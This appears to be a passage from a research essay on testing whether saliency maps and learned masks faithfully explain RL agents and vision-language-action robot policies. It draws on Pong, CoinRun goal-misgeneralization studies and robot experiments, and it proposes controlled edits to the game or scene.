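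The agents that Delfosse and colleagues tested don't seem to fit either of the last two rows, because an agent that could fall back on the ball would have kept playing when the opponent disappeared. A sparse mask for these agents should therefore include the opponent's paddle, and a generator trained with the game's background as its fill value might well find it. People could still easily misread the mask. The saliency maps already marked the opponent's paddle, but anyone who knows Pong would assume the agent was watching the opponent in order to hit the ball past it.

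Describing the screen as a list of objects doesn't remove the problem. In *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025) tried to work out Pong's rules from recorded play by fitting equations to the game's memory. Their equations captured most of the rules, but wrongly set the opponent's speed equal to the ball's vertical speed, because the two match almost all the time. One remedy they propose is to change the ball's speed and see whether the opponent's movement changes directly.

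### CoinRun and the coin that didn't matter

In CoinRun, an agent runs and jumps through a level, avoiding hazards, and earns a reward for reaching a coin, which is always at the right-hand end. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents this way and then placed the coin at random. The agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles.

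An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident, so the success rate needs a baseline. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would touch a coin it couldn't see. In a similar comparison in *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference could come from the standard agent being better at staying alive rather than from any interest in coins.

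Saliency had suggested that coins mattered to the agent. *Understanding RL Vision*, an earlier analysis of a CoinRun agent, found a feature in the network that responded to coins and raised the agent's estimate of the return, called the value estimate. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) applied the same tools to levels where the coin had been moved, and found that the coin generally no longer received positive attribution. The maps for ordinary levels may still have been accurate explanations of the value estimate, but that estimate doesn't determine the agent's actions. A mask trained to match the value estimate could mislead readers in the same way.

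A mask trained to match the action has another problem here, which is that no region of the screen corresponds to "go right". If the policy runs right even on a blank frame, an empty mask is enough to match the action on an easy stretch, and a mask that includes the coin matches it equally well.

Agents trained on different levels can develop different habits, which could help test masks. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in only 2% of training levels made agents much more likely to go for it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. A mask generator trained on ordinary levels for each kind of agent should mark the coin more often for the agent that pursues it. If the two sets of masks look alike, they don't reflect a difference that is obvious in the agents' behaviour.

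*Understanding RL Vision* also contains a case where changing the game supported the saliency map. The agent normally failed 0.37% of levels by hitting a buzzsaw. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible, this rose to 32.2%, while failures caused by other hazards stayed rare, so the agent clearly relied on seeing the saws. The researchers then edited the network to ignore the feature that their maps had linked to buzzsaws, which raised the failure rate to only 12.76%. The agent did use this feature, but removing it produced only about two fifths of the increase caused by making the saws invisible, so the agent must have had other ways of detecting them.

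### Robots that follow instructions

Researchers have recently run similar tests on vision-language-action models, which control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. These models usually learn from demonstrations rather than rewards, and most of the tests concern behaviour or internal attention rather than learned masks. The models' training data have the same weakness as Pong, because each scene tends to appear with one instruction and each object in one place.

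In *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026), all the models kept a high success rate on standard simulated tasks after the researchers removed the instruction. When given a new instruction in a familiar scene, they tended to carry out the task they had learned there. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes models trained with a visual cue that always matched the instruction. When the cue and the instruction disagreed, the baseline model followed the cue.

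In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used two changes to find out what six models rely on. They first swapped the requested object with another one and kept the instruction the same. Five models closed the gripper almost exclusively at the object's old place. The arm could have been following a habit linked to either the scene or the instruction, and separating these habits required both changes. For the second change, they kept the scene the same and asked for a different object. Three models went to the place that belonged to the scene's original task, while the other three mostly went to where the newly requested object had been during training.

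The sixth model, π0.5, is the most relevant to attention maps. When Zhang and colleagues moved a wine bottle, the share of attention from the bottle's name to the bottle's new position rose from 0% to 30%. Yet in 200 attempts with moved objects, the arm reached the object only 42 times, or 29 times if we exclude cases where the new position was a familiar target from another task.

They then blocked two routes inside the network. When they stopped the image features from receiving the instruction, reaches fell from 29 to 0, so the information about the object's location did influence the arm. When they stopped the action features from reading the instruction directly, reaches rose to 64, because the direct route had been directing the arm to the old place. Blocking that route made almost no difference in ordinary scenes, where the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts. An attention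 map of π0.5 can thus correctly show where the model locates the object but still mislead readers about where the arm will go.

Whole attempts are hard to compare step by step because they soon diverge. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) avoids this by recording one successful attempt and changing the instruction at each point where the model plans its next movements. The researchers compare the planned actions without carrying them out, so every comparison starts from the same situation. In Pong, researchers can similarly save the game, move the opponent's paddle, record the agent's action and restore the game. This test isolates the paddle's immediate effect on the agent's action but can't show how much a changed action matters later.

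### Problems with edited games

These tests require an environment that researchers can edit. ToyBox was built for this, but most games offer no such access. The source code of the Atari games is not public, so HackAtari overwrites the game's memory while the game runs. Finding the right part of the memory takes some investigation. Pong, for example, stores the opponent's height in two places, and the game ignores and overwrites a change to one of them, so it helps to check the redrawn frame to confirm that the edit worked. Researchers can move objects by hand in tests with a real robot, but they can only edit the pixels of recorded driving footage, where the car's response has no effect on what happens next.

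Edits can also change more than researchers intend. In a comment on jbkjr and Langosco's post, Jacob Hilton pointed out that their agent had trained on the original CoinRun, while the levels with moved coins came from a slightly different version of the game. The change in attribution may therefore have had more than one cause. In Pong, a lazy opponent is also easier to beat, which should help any agent that can still hit the ball, so the fall in scores may understate how much the agents depended on the opponent's movement.

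Even a clean edit can lead to a wrong description of what the agent relies on. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which suggests that it relies on colour more than shape. But the agent may not separate colour from shape as people do. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traced an apparent preference for shape to the colour channel that an agent happened to use to detect its goal. Repeating the test with several colours and shapes guards against this mistake.

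The hardest problem is that an edited game may take the policy outside its training experience. Blüml and colleagues shifted the protective shields in Space Invaders by a single pixel, a change people often don't notice. DQN's score fell from 4,173 to 1,314, while PPO's stayed about the same. Some networks are so brittle that almost any edit will lower their scores, so it would be odd to conclude from this drop that DQN's strategy depends on the exact position of the shields.

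To check whether an agent is merely brittle, researchers can pair the edit that tests the claim with a control edit of similar size that should be irrelevant, such as moving the score display. If both edits harm performance equally, the test has shown only brittleness. It also helps to test an agent that can't depend on the object in question, as Delfosse and colleagues did when they removed the opponent from an agent's inputs. Agents with a memory can remember the scene from before the edit. Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated edits don't suit such agents, so each test should start from a fresh copy of the saved game and of the agent's memory.

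For a learned mask that shows the ball but not the opponent's paddle, one could save 200 Pong states from different episodes and run three edits on each:

- Move only the opponent's paddle. The agent's action should stay the same.
- Move only the ball, far enough to call for a different action. The action should change accordingly, and a newly generated mask should follow the ball.
- Move the score display, as a control.

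If the first edit never changes the action, the true rate of change in such states is probably below about 1.5%. If the first edit often changes the action and the control edit doesn't, the mask has left out something the agent relies on. The test works best in states where the policy clearly prefers one action.
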